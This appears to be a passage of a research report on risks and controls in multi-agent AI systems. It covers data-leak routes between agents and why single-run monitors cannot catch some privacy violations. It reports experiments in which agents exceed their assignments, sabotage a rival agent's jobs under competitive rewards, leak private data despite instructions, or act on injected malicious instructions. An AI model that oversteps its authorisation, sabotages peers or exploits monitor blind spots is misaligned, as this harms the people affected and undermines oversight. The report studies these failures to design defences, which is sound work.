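A point in the graph is reachable from another if a chain of arrows leads to it. The firm's policy is that no outside address should be reachable from the salary file, and this chain violates it:

salary file → HR agent → mail agent → outside address

A reviewer who checks each permission separately can approve all three without noticing the chain. Removing the message link breaks this chain but may leave others. The salary could still travel through a notes folder that both agents use, or through an orchestrator that both report to, which connects every agent to every other in two steps.

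Like the broader of Miller and Shapiro's two estimates of authority, the graph shows what could happen if every agent on the path passed the data on. Agents told to keep the data private might not pass it on, but such instructions are weak protection, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026. It cites a 2024 paper by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models leaked private information in about 40% of tasks that involved summarising a meeting for several people, despite explicit privacy instructions. Newer models may leak less, but the path exists whichever model the firm uses.

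### A policy about two runs at once

A program that monitors the whole chain can detect the salary disclosure, because a figure from the salary file appears in an outside email. But Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that for one class of policy, even a program that monitors everything in a run can't detect a violation without raising false alarms.

Their example is an assistant that schedules a team meeting. The user allows it to share when she is free or busy, but not why. The assistant can read the whole calendar, including the reasons. Consider two runs of the same task:

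| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a time for a team meeting | The same |
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | The same |
| Reason another slot is busy | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Both offers are fine, since both slots are free. But the runs differ only in the reason, so the assistant's choice depended on something the user had told it not to share. Anyone who knew the pattern could learn about the interview from the offer of slot 11.

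Pandey and colleagues define the policy as a condition on every pair of runs, t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the declared purpose and any other input that isn't sensitive, and hi(t) is the sensitive information the agent may read. D picks out the part of that information the purpose allows the agent to use, such as which slots are free. The agent's disclosure is obs(t), and α keeps the parts that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered but not the exact wording. If everything the agent may use is the same in two runs, its disclosures must also match in the parts that matter to the policy.

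The proof compares a run with itself. The inputs and the disclosure are the same, so a single run always satisfies the condition. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never flags a compliant run therefore can't flag any run, and it misses every violation. This is true of any method the monitor might use, including a very capable language model. Pandey and colleagues model only one agent, but the argument also applies to a group of agents, because the group's combined record is still one run.

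In the report's notation, e and e′ could be two environments that differ only in the reason for the busy slot. The policy requires F(R, b, e) and F(R, b, e′) to give the same disclosures. The policy doesn't rule out either offer, so a list of forbidden outcomes can't express it.

The theorem does not rule out monitors that raise false alarms. For example, a monitor could block every offer once the assistant has read the reasons. This would prevent the leak but also block nearly every honest offer.

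Comparing two runs can mislead when agents choose partly at random. An assistant that tossed a coin between slots 10 and 11 would offer different slots in half of all pairs of runs without leaking anything. An auditor should instead test whether the reason changes the probability of each offer, which takes many runs. By common statistical standards, the auditor would need nearly 400 runs of each situation to detect a change from 50% to 60% in how often the assistant offers slot 10. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs is enough to answer the question for every possible agent.

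### Nine models as judges

Pandey and colleagues then asked nine language models to judge the scheduling runs in ten scenarios, three times each. The models first saw the runs one step at a time, as a guard that approves individual tool calls would. They then saw both runs together. The table shows how many times out of 30 each model objected.

| Model | Leaking pair, step by step | Harmless pair, step by step | Leaking pair, shown together |
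|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Qwen3.7-max, Qwen3-30B (each) | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 17 |

All nine models objected every time to an obvious violation, in which an instruction hidden in the material led the agent to forward information to an outsider. They let the leaking pair through because no single step in it was wrong, not simply because they were lenient. Kimi's three objections were to individual steps, and it made a similar objection to a harmless pair, so the objections don't show that it detected the leak.

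The last column is weaker evidence that paired judging would work in practice. In the harmless pairs, the assistant offered the same slot both times, and Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the models objected when shown each of those pairs together. The test also didn't include an assistant that picks between free slots at random. A model that objected whenever two offers differed would score 30 out of 30 here but still raise many false alarms in use.

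The judges' results don't show how often agents leak this way, either. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scheduling agent, the researchers found no leaks in 80 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Their first analysis had reported a leak, but when they read the raw outputs, they found that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions and their software had counted a difference in wording. The choice of α therefore matters, because a definition of disclosure that includes irrelevant details will produce false positives.

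Pandey and colleagues surveyed six published designs for guarding agents and found that none compares one run with another. They judged the designs from their descriptions, without running the software, but their theorem implies that examining single runs better could not close this gap without false alarms.

### Searching for combinations before deployment

The salary route is easier to find because it exists in the permissions before any agent runs. But a company with 20 agents has 190 pairs to check, as well as longer chains. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes searching for dangerous combinations across all of a company's agents. Least privilege limits what each agent can do directly, while "least autonomy" also limits what it could bring about through agents it can influence.

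The analysis starts with a tree of the company's resources, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and teams. It measures how far apart two actions are in this tree. For actions on different resources, the distance is

d(a, b) = s × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources. D is 0 if only the whole company contains both, and each extra level divides the distance by four. The factor s runs from 1 to 2 and depends on the more sensitive of the two resources. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

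Two agents "meet" if one can write something the other can read, or if they can message each other. Parisel treats messages as two-way even when work flows in only one direction, because a reply can carry instructions back. When two agents meet through a shared resource, Parisel calculates the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. When they meet through messages, he compares all their permissions. He draws an arrow from the first agent to the second if this distance is at least θ, a threshold the company chooses. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself, plus everything that the agents reachable by following the arrows can do.

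The search looks for three dangerous combinations:

- an agent can approve another agent's access and also influence that agent;
- an agent can influence the agent that approves its access;
- an agent can influence another, and the actions within their reach cover two areas that the company has said must stay apart.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it has none of these combinations, the company has explicitly allowed every arrow, and no agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a second limit, τ.

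In one of Parisel's worked cases, a requester wants access to a protected release and a decider rules on the request. The requester writes evidence to a review queue and can also write the finance department's market-risk report. The decider reads the queue and the engineering department's deployment policy. Finance and engineering both belong to the operations division, at depth 1, and s is 1.75, so the distance between the report and the policy is

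1.75 × 2^−3 = 0.219.

Parisel sets θ at this same value, so there is an arrow from the requester to the decider. The analysis flags the pair because the requester can influence the agent that rules on its request. Neither agent would stand out individually, since both are well within the example's τ of 0.5.

A weakness of this warning is that removing one permission can turn it off without reducing the risk. Suppose the decider can no longer read the deployment policy. The largest remaining distance is then between the market-risk report and the review queue, which are both in finance, at depth 2. That distance is 1.75 × 2^−5, or 0.055, so the arrow and the warning disappear. But the requester can still write the evidence that the decider reads, so it can mislead the decider just as easily as before.

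The analysis has a similar gap in the salary example. If HR and external communications are separate divisions and s is again 1.75, the distance between reading salaries and sending outside email is 1.75 × 2^−1, or 0.875. Because the agents can message each other, the analysis draws arrows both ways. It flags the pair if the firm has said that salaries and outside email must stay apart. But suppose the agents instead share a folder, which is the only place the HR agent can write and the only place the mail agent can read. The analysis then compares the folder with itself and gets a distance of zero. The danger lies in what the HR agent reads and what the mail agent sends, but the rule for shared resources covers neither, so the analysis misses the route.

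Setting θ to zero would catch both cases, but every pair of agents with a shared resource or a message link would then have an arrow, and the firm would have to review every arrow. The basic graph of files, agents and addresses finds the folder route without a threshold, but it doesn't help rank the routes it finds.

The calculation takes little computing. With 50 agents that have 40 permissions each, a computer would compare about four million pairs of actions. Describing the company correctly is harder, because the description must cover its resources, their sensitivity, which approvals open which resources, and which areas must stay apart. If nobody lists outside email as an area to keep apart from salaries, the search for forbidden combinations won't flag steps that together send salary data to an outside address.

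Parisel presents the result as a prompt for review and doesn't claim that a flagged path carries real data. The model ignores time and the order of events, so it can flag a route that an approval step would close. It also treats all message links alike, whether they carry free text or a form with two fields. The paper contains no test on a working company, so nobody yet knows how many of the model's warnings would be false.

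### Remedies and their costs

*Risks and Controls* discusses many of the same issues in practical terms. It recommends making sure that an organisation's agents can't do serious harm with the actions collectively available to them, and it lists controls that each organisation can choose from. The table compares four remedies with the most similar controls in that report.

| Remedy | Salary route | Calendar leak | Nearest controls in *Risks and Controls* |
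|---|---|---|---|
| Track where data came from | Blocks it if the labels survive every handoff | Misses it | Taint tracing, plan-as-code |
| Limit what a whole task may disclose | Limits the amount | Misses it | Caps on actions and resources |
| Keep incompatible permissions in separate agents | Fails while a route connects the agents | Prevents it if the agent that replies sees only free slots | Separate contexts, minimum data |
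| Cut or narrow message routes | Blocks it if no other route remains | No effect within one agent | Monitored channels, structured handoffs |

Taint tracing follows data from its source, much as SEAgent's graph does. In the salary example, a label would follow the figure from the file to the HR agent's message and then to the email, and a reference monitor could refuse to send that email. Plan-as-code applies the same idea more strictly. An agent writes a short program to process the data, and a special interpreter runs it, tracks each value's origin and blocks any flow to a forbidden destination.

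The main drawback of tracking is lost work. Once the mail agent has read a message with a salary in it, any later email might contain that salary in different words. The monitor has to refuse those emails, ask a person about them or clear the agent's context. Pandey and colleagues call false alarms the usual downside of this method but don't measure them. SEAgent's refusals over Wikipedia, described earlier, were false alarms of this kind. Labels also miss the calendar leak, because the assistant copies nothing from the confidential entry into its reply.

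Limits that apply to a whole task have better experimental support. Pandey and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable by itself, but together they could exceed what the user had agreed to. The agent exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose made almost no difference, as 20 of 60 runs still failed. A guard that kept a running total and blocked anything beyond the limit reduced the failures to zero, and it blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma 4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

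The guard worked because the user's consent came with a clear limit. A firm has to choose such a limit for every kind of task, and disclosing even one salary may be too much. With several agents, the limit has to cover everything they disclose together, as with the spending limits for helpers. The caps in *Risks and Controls* are easier to set but less precise, because they limit actions and resource use and can still allow one email containing the whole payroll.

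Separating incompatible permissions, the most familiar remedy, works only if the firm also controls the links between agents. In the salary example, the firm had already given the two permissions to different agents, but the message link joined them again. *Risks and Controls* recommends a fresh context for each task and each person served, so that one person's data can't appear in another's answer. The agents then lose what they learned earlier and may have to ask for it or look it up again.

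Cutting the message link is simple, but it also stops legitimate work that needs both permissions, such as emailing a job offer that has to include a salary. A narrower link can allow this. In a method that *Risks and Controls* calls reference indirection, agents work with placeholders instead of real values. The HR agent would send a form with an applicant's number and a placeholder for the salary. Trusted software would check that the email was going to that applicant and then insert the figure. The mail agent would never see a salary, so it couldn't send one to anybody else.

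The firm has to design the form and protect the software that fills it in. If the form has a free-text field, the HR agent can still type a salary there. *Risks and Controls* warns that fixed formats reduce leaks but don't eliminate them, and recommends filtering outgoing content as a last check. These filters work best on structured fields, because a model can word the same fact in many ways in ordinary text.

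For the calendar leak, limiting what the assistant can read works better than any monitor. If software gives it only the free and busy slots, both runs in the example start from identical information, so the reason for a busy slot can't affect the offer. This is less convenient for the user, since the assistant can no longer move a casual coffee to make room for the team. Pandey and colleagues also suggest producing the reply in a second run that sees only the permitted information. This keeps the full calendar available for other work but requires an extra run.

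If an agent does need the sensitive information, the remaining option is for an auditor to compare runs offline, changing one confidential detail at a time and checking whether the answers change. *Risks and Controls* recommends tests of the same form to check whether an agent's behaviour changes when the only difference is whether its prompt describes it as monitored. Audits for leaks take many runs, and someone must first decide which details to vary. If the agent has already been in use, another organisation may have the leaked information, and the firm can't force that organisation to forget it.

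## Do agents stay within their assignment when their permissions are wider?

The salary leak required two agents, each doing its own job. A single agent can also cause trouble by doing work assigned to someone else. Let P be the set of actions an agent has permission to take, and D the subset its assignment covers. The gap between permission and assignment is P \ D, the permitted actions that fall outside the assignment.

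Suppose the invoice company runs two payers. The first handles suppliers A to M and the second N to Z, but their shared role lets either put any invoice on hold. If the first payer holds an invoice from a supplier called Turner, the action is in P but outside D. *Permitted but Unauthorized*, a November 2026 study by Shravya Kanchi, defines this as a violation because the hold also changes the state of the system. Reading Turner's invoice would not be a violation. Gaps like this between permissions and assignments are common because companies rarely update roles, while assignments can change every hour.

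### Paying an agent to beat its peer

Kanchi's main experiment uses the shared release platform mentioned at the start of the report. Two agents running on the same model must each complete a sequence of jobs by round 12 while competing for a limited number of machines. In simulations, an agent that plays perfectly finishes by round 10 without touching the other agent's jobs. Cancelling or restarting the other agent's jobs, which Kanchi calls crossing, reduces that agent's score from 100 to 0.

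Agent i's reward is

R = (1 − λ)Sᵢ + λ(50 + (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/2),

where Sᵢ is its own score, Sⱼ is the other agent's score and λ sets how much the comparison between them matters. At λ = 0, the agent is rewarded only for its own result. At λ = 1, only the difference counts.

| Own score | Other's score | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
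| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Under purely relative reward, an agent gains 50 points by lowering the other agent's score from 100 to 0, regardless of its own score. A failing agent gains exactly as much by ruining the other's release as by finishing its own. It would gain nothing by doing so if each agent were rewarded only for its own result.

### Listing the action

Kanchi kept the permissions and the task the same and varied three other things: whether the reward was independent or competitive, whether the prompt listed the action against the other agent's jobs as a candidate, and whether the prompt stated that action's payoff. The tool was available in every condition, so an agent that thought of crossing could make the call even when the prompt didn't list it. Each combination had 52 episodes per model, and the table shows how many included a crossing.

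| Reward | Action listed | Payoff stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The first row combines four conditions, none of which had any crossings. Once the action was on the list, competition clearly raised crossings for Sonnet 4.5, but the increases for the other two models could be due to chance. Also stating the payoff had a large effect on all three models, even though the rules of the game already implied it. DeepSeek's crossings rose from 3 to 48.

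A result of 0 crossings in 52 episodes is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0 to about 7%, based on a 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for a proportion. If the true rate were 5%, about one in 14 sets of 52 episodes would contain no crossing. Twelve such results are stronger evidence than one, but they aren't 624 independent trials, because Kanchi reused the same starting states in every condition. GLM-5 also returned empty text on 28% to 35% of its calls in two unlisted conditions, so it couldn't have crossed on those calls.

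In an earlier test, each of two agents had one incident to resolve from a queue of security incidents. The pattern was similar, though there were only ten episodes per condition. Sonnet 4.5 crossed in 0 episodes when the action was unlisted, 6 when it was listed and 9 when its effect was stated. GLM-5 crossed in 1, 4 and 9. Kanchi writes that no model crossed when the action was unlisted, but the accompanying table includes the one GLM-5 episode, so leaving the action off the list made it rare but did not rule it out.

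Kanchi's experiment shows that two systems with identical permissions can have very different violation rates, so an auditor who reads only the access policy would miss the difference. Kanchi concludes that the way the prompt represents actions, "not permission", governs the behaviour. The experiment can't rule out a role for permission, because permissions never changed and no crossing would have succeeded without permission.

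The effect of listing has at least two possible explanations. The list may save the agent from having to think of the action, or it may suggest that the designers consider the action acceptable. An entry that states a payoff looks rather like an offer. As with Chen's sentence naming who would be eliminated, the added words both inform the agent and draw its attention, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

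The agents' written reasoning suggests that the reward influenced their behavior. In 347 of 396 crossings on the release platform, including those outside the main experiment, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its standing relative to the other agent. However, the agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any of the main experiment's 1,247 episodes, although a perfect player could have done so honestly. The results therefore don't show that agents sabotage a peer when they could realistically succeed without doing so.

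### The models that declined

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never crossed the limits of their assignment in 50 episodes each. However, 20 of those 100 episodes left the action unlisted, and the older models almost never crossed in that condition either. The fairest comparison is the incident queue with the action's effect stated, where each newer model crossed in 0 of 10 episodes, while Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in 9 of 10. This difference is large, but a model that crosses 20% of the time would still complete ten episodes without crossing about one time in nine. Opus 5.5 may also have recognised that it was in a test.

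The newer models often named the tempting action and explained why they declined it. They mentioned harm or fairness in about 88% of these explanations, and whose job it was in only about 28%. An agent that avoids harm but gives little weight to its assignment might still go beyond it when it sees no one who would be harmed, for instance by tidying another agent's files because they look abandoned.

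Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents are less likely to take a forbidden action when it is harmful. They wrote 91 pairs of tasks in which the action either caused direct harm to safety or privacy or did not. Agents took it in 17.9% of runs when it caused such harm and 20.8% when it did not, a gap small enough to be chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a clear difference, with 17.9% for harmful actions and 24.4% for the others. Kanchi tested different models, so the refusals of the two newer Claude models may still depend on harm.

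### Exceeding an instruction without a rival

The agents in Kanchi's experiment had a written assignment and a reason to break it. Most agents have only an instruction, with no rival and no precise list of what is assigned to them. For example, a user might ask an assistant to suggest which emails to delete and find that it has already deleted some.

Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents that went beyond their instructions. In each task, the software doesn't block the unauthorised action, but the agent can finish without it. They tested four 2026 models on every task in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) and at two levels of reasoning effort. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rates ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, harness and effort. More reasoning made almost no difference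 overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high).

Zhang and colleagues' results don't support their inference that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures and added pressures to them, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. But the test also misses any violations that aren't listed for the task. *SNARE* (2026) reports a nearly identical rate, 19.51% of 10,000 runs by coding agents on harmless tasks, but this agreement means little because its software deliberately allocates more runs to the scenarios that most often cause overstepping.

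How often agents overstep depends heavily on how clearly the instruction states its limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Claude Code took no out-of-scope actions when the prompt explicitly stated what the user had consented to. Removing that statement raised the rate to 17.1% on the same scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, had the lowest rates in the study.

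In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) also found that models respect explicit limits. Three models given a written rule on when to ask the user applied it with 97% to 100% accuracy. Without such a rule, ten models judged proposed actions in pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the user had asked for the action. For example, a calendar edit followed either a request to move a meeting or a request to check for conflicts and report back. Every model chose to go ahead at least 78 percentage points less often when the user hadn't asked for the action.

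However, when Pochampally gave the models the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools, all ten stopped to ask the user less often than they had when judging the actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The tool version also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission, so the study can't show which difference caused the drop.

In these studies, agents mostly kept to a clear limit when they had no incentive to cross it. Kanchi's agents also had a clear limit, but Sonnet 4.5 crossed it in all 52 episodes when the reward was competitive and the prompt listed the action with its payoff. The models and tasks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, it gives the invoice company a reason to test its payers under the bonus scheme it will use, because a payer that keeps to its supplier list under a flat reward may not when it competes with another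 payer.

People don't always want agents to stick to their instructions either. Pochampally had three computer-science students label the scenarios, and in 8 of the 12 cases where the user hadn't asked for the action, a majority would still have taken it. A benchmark that marks every step outside D as a failure is therefore stricter than these students were.

### What tools and their descriptions add

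Having a tool makes it possible for an agent to overstep, and may also change how the agent treats a rule. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B a banking policy that banned transfers above $1,000 and splitting larger sums to get around the limit. With no tools, the models could only answer in text, and Llama never recommended a violation. With a transfer tool, Llama attempted or made a forbidden transfer in up to 85% of scenarios, depending on how the request was worded. In one case, the agent without tools refused to send $2,000, while the agent with tools sent $1,000 twice.

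Kanchi cites this work as evidence that tools affect safety, but Yu and colleagues compare having a tool with not having one, while Kanchi's agents always have the tool and only the list changes. An agent without tools can't make a forbidden transfer, so the fair baseline is the advice it gives in text. Mistral's advice broke the policy in up to 18% of scenarios. Both models are also small or old by late 2026 standards, so the 85% figure is weak evidence about current ones.

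Yu and colleagues count attempted violations separately from completed ones. In one group of scenarios, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs where the software blocked such transfers, but completed one in only 41% of runs where the software allowed them. The researchers argue that blocking hides a tendency to break rules. It can, because a blocked transfer doesn't appear in the accounts. But blocking can't explain why the second figure is lower, because nothing was blocked in those runs.

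A tool's description can also encourage restraint. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, gave eight models 544 tasks with six tools each. Three were ordinary tools, such as a form that changes an employee's manager and logs the change. The other three did the same job with far more power, for example by writing directly to the database. Any of the six could finish the task, but the first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, which gave the agent a reason to try a more powerful one.

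The researchers then added a note to each description with the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The share of tasks in which agents used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones fell by up to 19.3 percentage points. A similar note about response times had no such effect, so the content mattered and not just the extra text. On most models, though, the note mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. The best result came from combining the note with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. With both, one model went from completing 18.8% of tasks without a powerful tool to 51.1%, and it either left the rest unfinished or used more power than necessary.

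Listing a harmful action doesn't always make agents use it. In *The Energy Society* (2026), five small models competed to stay active, and they almost never chose a listed sabotage action, even though it used little energy. Their instructions were to maximise their own energy and didn't mention beating anyone. This fits Kanchi's result that listing the action produced no crossings when rewards were independent and the action's payoff wasn't stated.

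According to *ToolMenuBench* (2026), a longer menu of tools guarantees that the right one is present but adds plausible wrong ones, and changing the menu alone can substantially change how often an agent completes its task. The simplest improvement for the two payers would be to show each one only its own suppliers' invoices as candidates for a hold. This would take little effort and wouldn't change their role, but each payer could still hold any invoice by writing the call itself.

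### Restraint or narrower permissions

Kanchi argues that an agent should respect its assignment even when no software forces it to. Similarly, a company expects an engineer with access to every server not to restart another team's service, and it doesn't rewrite its access policy each time it reassigns a job. Agents that restrain themselves could also keep broad permissions for emergencies, such as covering for a payer that has stopped working.

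Some evidence suggests that training can teach agents to use less authority than their permissions allow. Tu and Tu trained a small model to do this and also tested it on 200 tasks from families that were absent from training. They report that it completed all 1,020 attempts without using excess authority, compared with 689 for the untrained model. These tasks still ran in the same environment as the training tasks, with the same kinds of checks, and none involved a rival whose failure would benefit the agent.

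The alternative is to narrow permissions until the agent's restraint no longer matters. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the effect of narrowing permissions while keeping the agent's decision the same. Five small models read material containing hidden malicious instructions and then chose an action. Software recorded each choice and replayed it under different permissions, resetting the system before each replay. The harmful action ran in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases under broad permissions, depending on the model, and in none when permissions were limited to the task's actions and resources.

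The models chose out-of-scope actions 2,054 times, and narrowing the permissions didn't change any of those choices. In the report's notation, R changed and b did not. The zero result is partly built into the study, because Hagverdiyev wrote a correct list of permitted actions for every task and left the harmful ones off. No legitimate tool request was refused either, but a company with less accurate lists would block some legitimate work. The study didn't check whether the agents' final answers were correct.

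Kanchi tested two defences of this kind in a revised version of the incident queue, where both agents had enough time to meet their deadlines. The first was a reference monitor that refused any action on an incident assigned to the other agent. The second was a smaller language model that read each call and the assignment record, then allowed or refused the call. The table shows results from 40 episodes per model in each condition.

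| Model | Crossings, no defence | Peer's missed deadlines, no defence | With monitor | With judging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns count crossings. Both defences also reduced the peer's avoidable missed deadlines to zero, except for one episode with Sonnet 4.5 under the judging model. The monitor was certain to stop every crossing because it applies the same test that Kanchi uses to detect one. The more informative result is that, with the monitor, both agents finished on time in all 40 episodes for every model, compared with 16 for Sonnet 4.5 and 21 for DeepSeek without a defence. The judging model made no wrongful refusals under the study's main definition, but it added 10 to 30 model calls per episode.

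These results weaken Kanchi's claim, discussed earlier, that permissions can't follow assignments in real systems. Kanchi says the monitor leaves P wider than D because the agents' roles don't change. But if a permission is an action the software will not stop, a monitor that refuses everything outside D makes P equal to D. Like the attribute rules described earlier, the monitor checks a record of assignments. The company does need such a record, and Kanchi's was unusually tidy, with one owner for every incident and no changes during an episode.

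Relying on agents' restraint alone is therefore hard to justify when software can look up who is responsible for what. The invoice company already knows which payer handles which supplier, so its payment software can block a hold placed by the wrong payer. If the company relied on restraint instead, it would have to retest the payers whenever it changed the model, the bonus or the list of suggested actions.

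Software limits are a weaker substitute for an agent's own restraint when the boundary depends on what an instruction means. If a user asks an agent to clear the junk out of a folder, software can confine the agent to that folder but can't distinguish junk from an old file that holds the only copy of a password, whereas the agent can ask the user. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% of runs where they didn't. The agents chose when to ask, so the tasks in the two groups may have differed. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, which gave a clear limit to the agents that asked.

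Agents can also do harm without leaving their assignment. In the one episode where Sonnet 4.5's peer still missed its deadline, the judging model had blocked Sonnet 4.5's attempt to act outside its assignment, but something Sonnet 4.5 did to its own incident caused the delay. Neither defence would refuse such an action, because both check only whose incident it concerns, not how it affects the other agent.

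## When do learned agents break the separation between rules and behaviour?

Most of the experiments so far varied either the rules or the agents and held the other fixed. Their results help a designer only if the agents would keep choosing the same way under new rules, and if the rules stay fixed while the agents work. Learned agents can violate both conditions. An agent may respond to a rule's wording as well as to what the rule allows, or change its behaviour after working under the rule for a while. It may also help write or apply the rule, or find an action that the designers didn't know was possible.

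The equation outcome = F(R, b, e) still holds formally in all these cases if b includes an agent's response to every possible wording, memory and software flaw, because b then never changes. Nobody could measure a behaviour defined that broadly, so in practice the separation means that a company observes its agents under R₁ and uses what it learns to predict the outcome under R₂.

### The same payoffs in different words

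Economists usually describe a rule by the actions it allows and the payoffs that follow, so two texts with the same actions and payoffs state the same rule. Mechanism design also assumes that each participant has a fixed "type", which includes its preferences. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that this assumption fails for language models, because the same model can rank the same outcomes differently under different prompts. It replaces the fixed type with a function that takes a prompt and returns a probability for each possible set of preferences. For example, the proof that no student gains by lying about their ranking of schools under deferred acceptance takes the student's true ranking as given. If the ranking depends on the prompt, whoever writes the prompt has already influenced the match.

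The same model of an agent includes a limit on how many steps ahead it can reason correctly. A penalty that lies beyond that limit may not reliably deter the agent, even if it would want to avoid the penalty. The evidence given for this limit is that GPT-4 solved only 53.4% of games in which it knew all the payoffs. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence of how far current models can look ahead.

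*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates how wording affects cooperation in four two-player games. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 2. Defecting therefore gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, whether that player is called a friend or a business partner. Yet across three models and all four games, a story about sharing with a friend raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with a business story. The estimate comes from rates reconstructed from earlier publications, not from new runs, with a deliberate 30% reduction for caution.

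Part of the effect could arise because the word "friend" changes what the agent believes about the other player, without changing its preferences. In another of the four games, the Stag Hunt, cooperating yields 10 if the other player cooperates and 2 if not, while defecting yields 5 if the other player cooperates and 3 if not. An agent that expects more cooperation from a friend therefore has a selfish reason to cooperate. That explanation doesn't work for a selfish agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the pooled figure doesn't separate the two games.

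Readers can also disagree about which game a text describes. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned six standard games into 1,535 stories about AI risks, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Two people read 30 of the stories and agreed on the underlying game in 26. In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, the share of choices that were best for both sides together ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. That gap may come partly from how the models understood the stories and partly from what they were willing to do.

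Wording doesn't always matter this much. *Corrupted by Reasoning* reframed its common-fund contribution game as a community project without changing the mechanics. Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still tended to defect, although o1-mini contributed somewhat more. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) cites earlier work in which wording sometimes mattered about as much as the choice of model. A designer can't tell in advance which case applies. Chen's sentence naming the agent that bears the loss and Kanchi's list of candidate actions both changed what agents did even though payoffs stayed the same, so tests should use the exact text the agents will read.

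### Behaviour that adapts to the rule

Suppose an agent at the invoice company answers questions about suppliers, and for one task it reads all 100 supplier records in a single call. To limit what a deceived agent could leak, the company caps each call at 10 records. If the agent still made one call per task, the cap would cut its access by 90%. But one call now gives it an incomplete answer, so it learns to make ten calls and read all 100 records.

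| Rule | Records read if the agent makes one call | Records read if it makes ten |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 | 100 |
| 10 records per call | 10 | 100 |
| 10 records per task | 10 | 10 |

Let b(R) be the behaviour that agents settle into under R. The company predicted F(R₂, b(R₁), e), which assumes that agents keep their behaviour from R₁, but it got F(R₂, b(R₂), e). The cap per task holds under either behaviour because it limits the number of records per task, which is what the company cares about. However, it also blocks legitimate tasks that need more than 10 records, whereas the cap per call only slows them down.

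The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, describes this mistake. *ADAGE* (2025), a framework for simulating economies, paraphrases the argument. A model of an economy consists of people's decision rules. Those rules are the best responses to current conditions, so a change in policy changes both the rules and the model. We therefore can't simply use data from before the change to predict what happens after it. Simulations whose agents follow fixed, handwritten rules have the same fault.

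In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the separation between rules and behaviour by letting both the agents and the planner that sets their taxes learn. In their simulated economy, four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for income. Each agent learns by trial and error to get the most income after tax for the least work. The planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every tax year, and the software shares the revenue equally among the agents. The planner learns to maximise a measure of social welfare, such as equality multiplied by productivity.

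This two-level learning is unstable because the planner's tax changes alter the rewards the agents are learning from, and its earlier results go out of date as the agents adapt. Zheng and colleagues therefore staggered the learning. The agents first learned without the full cost of labour or taxes. They then faced highly random tax rates to learn how to respond to many schedules before the planner began to optimise. After that, the planner and agents adapted gradually.

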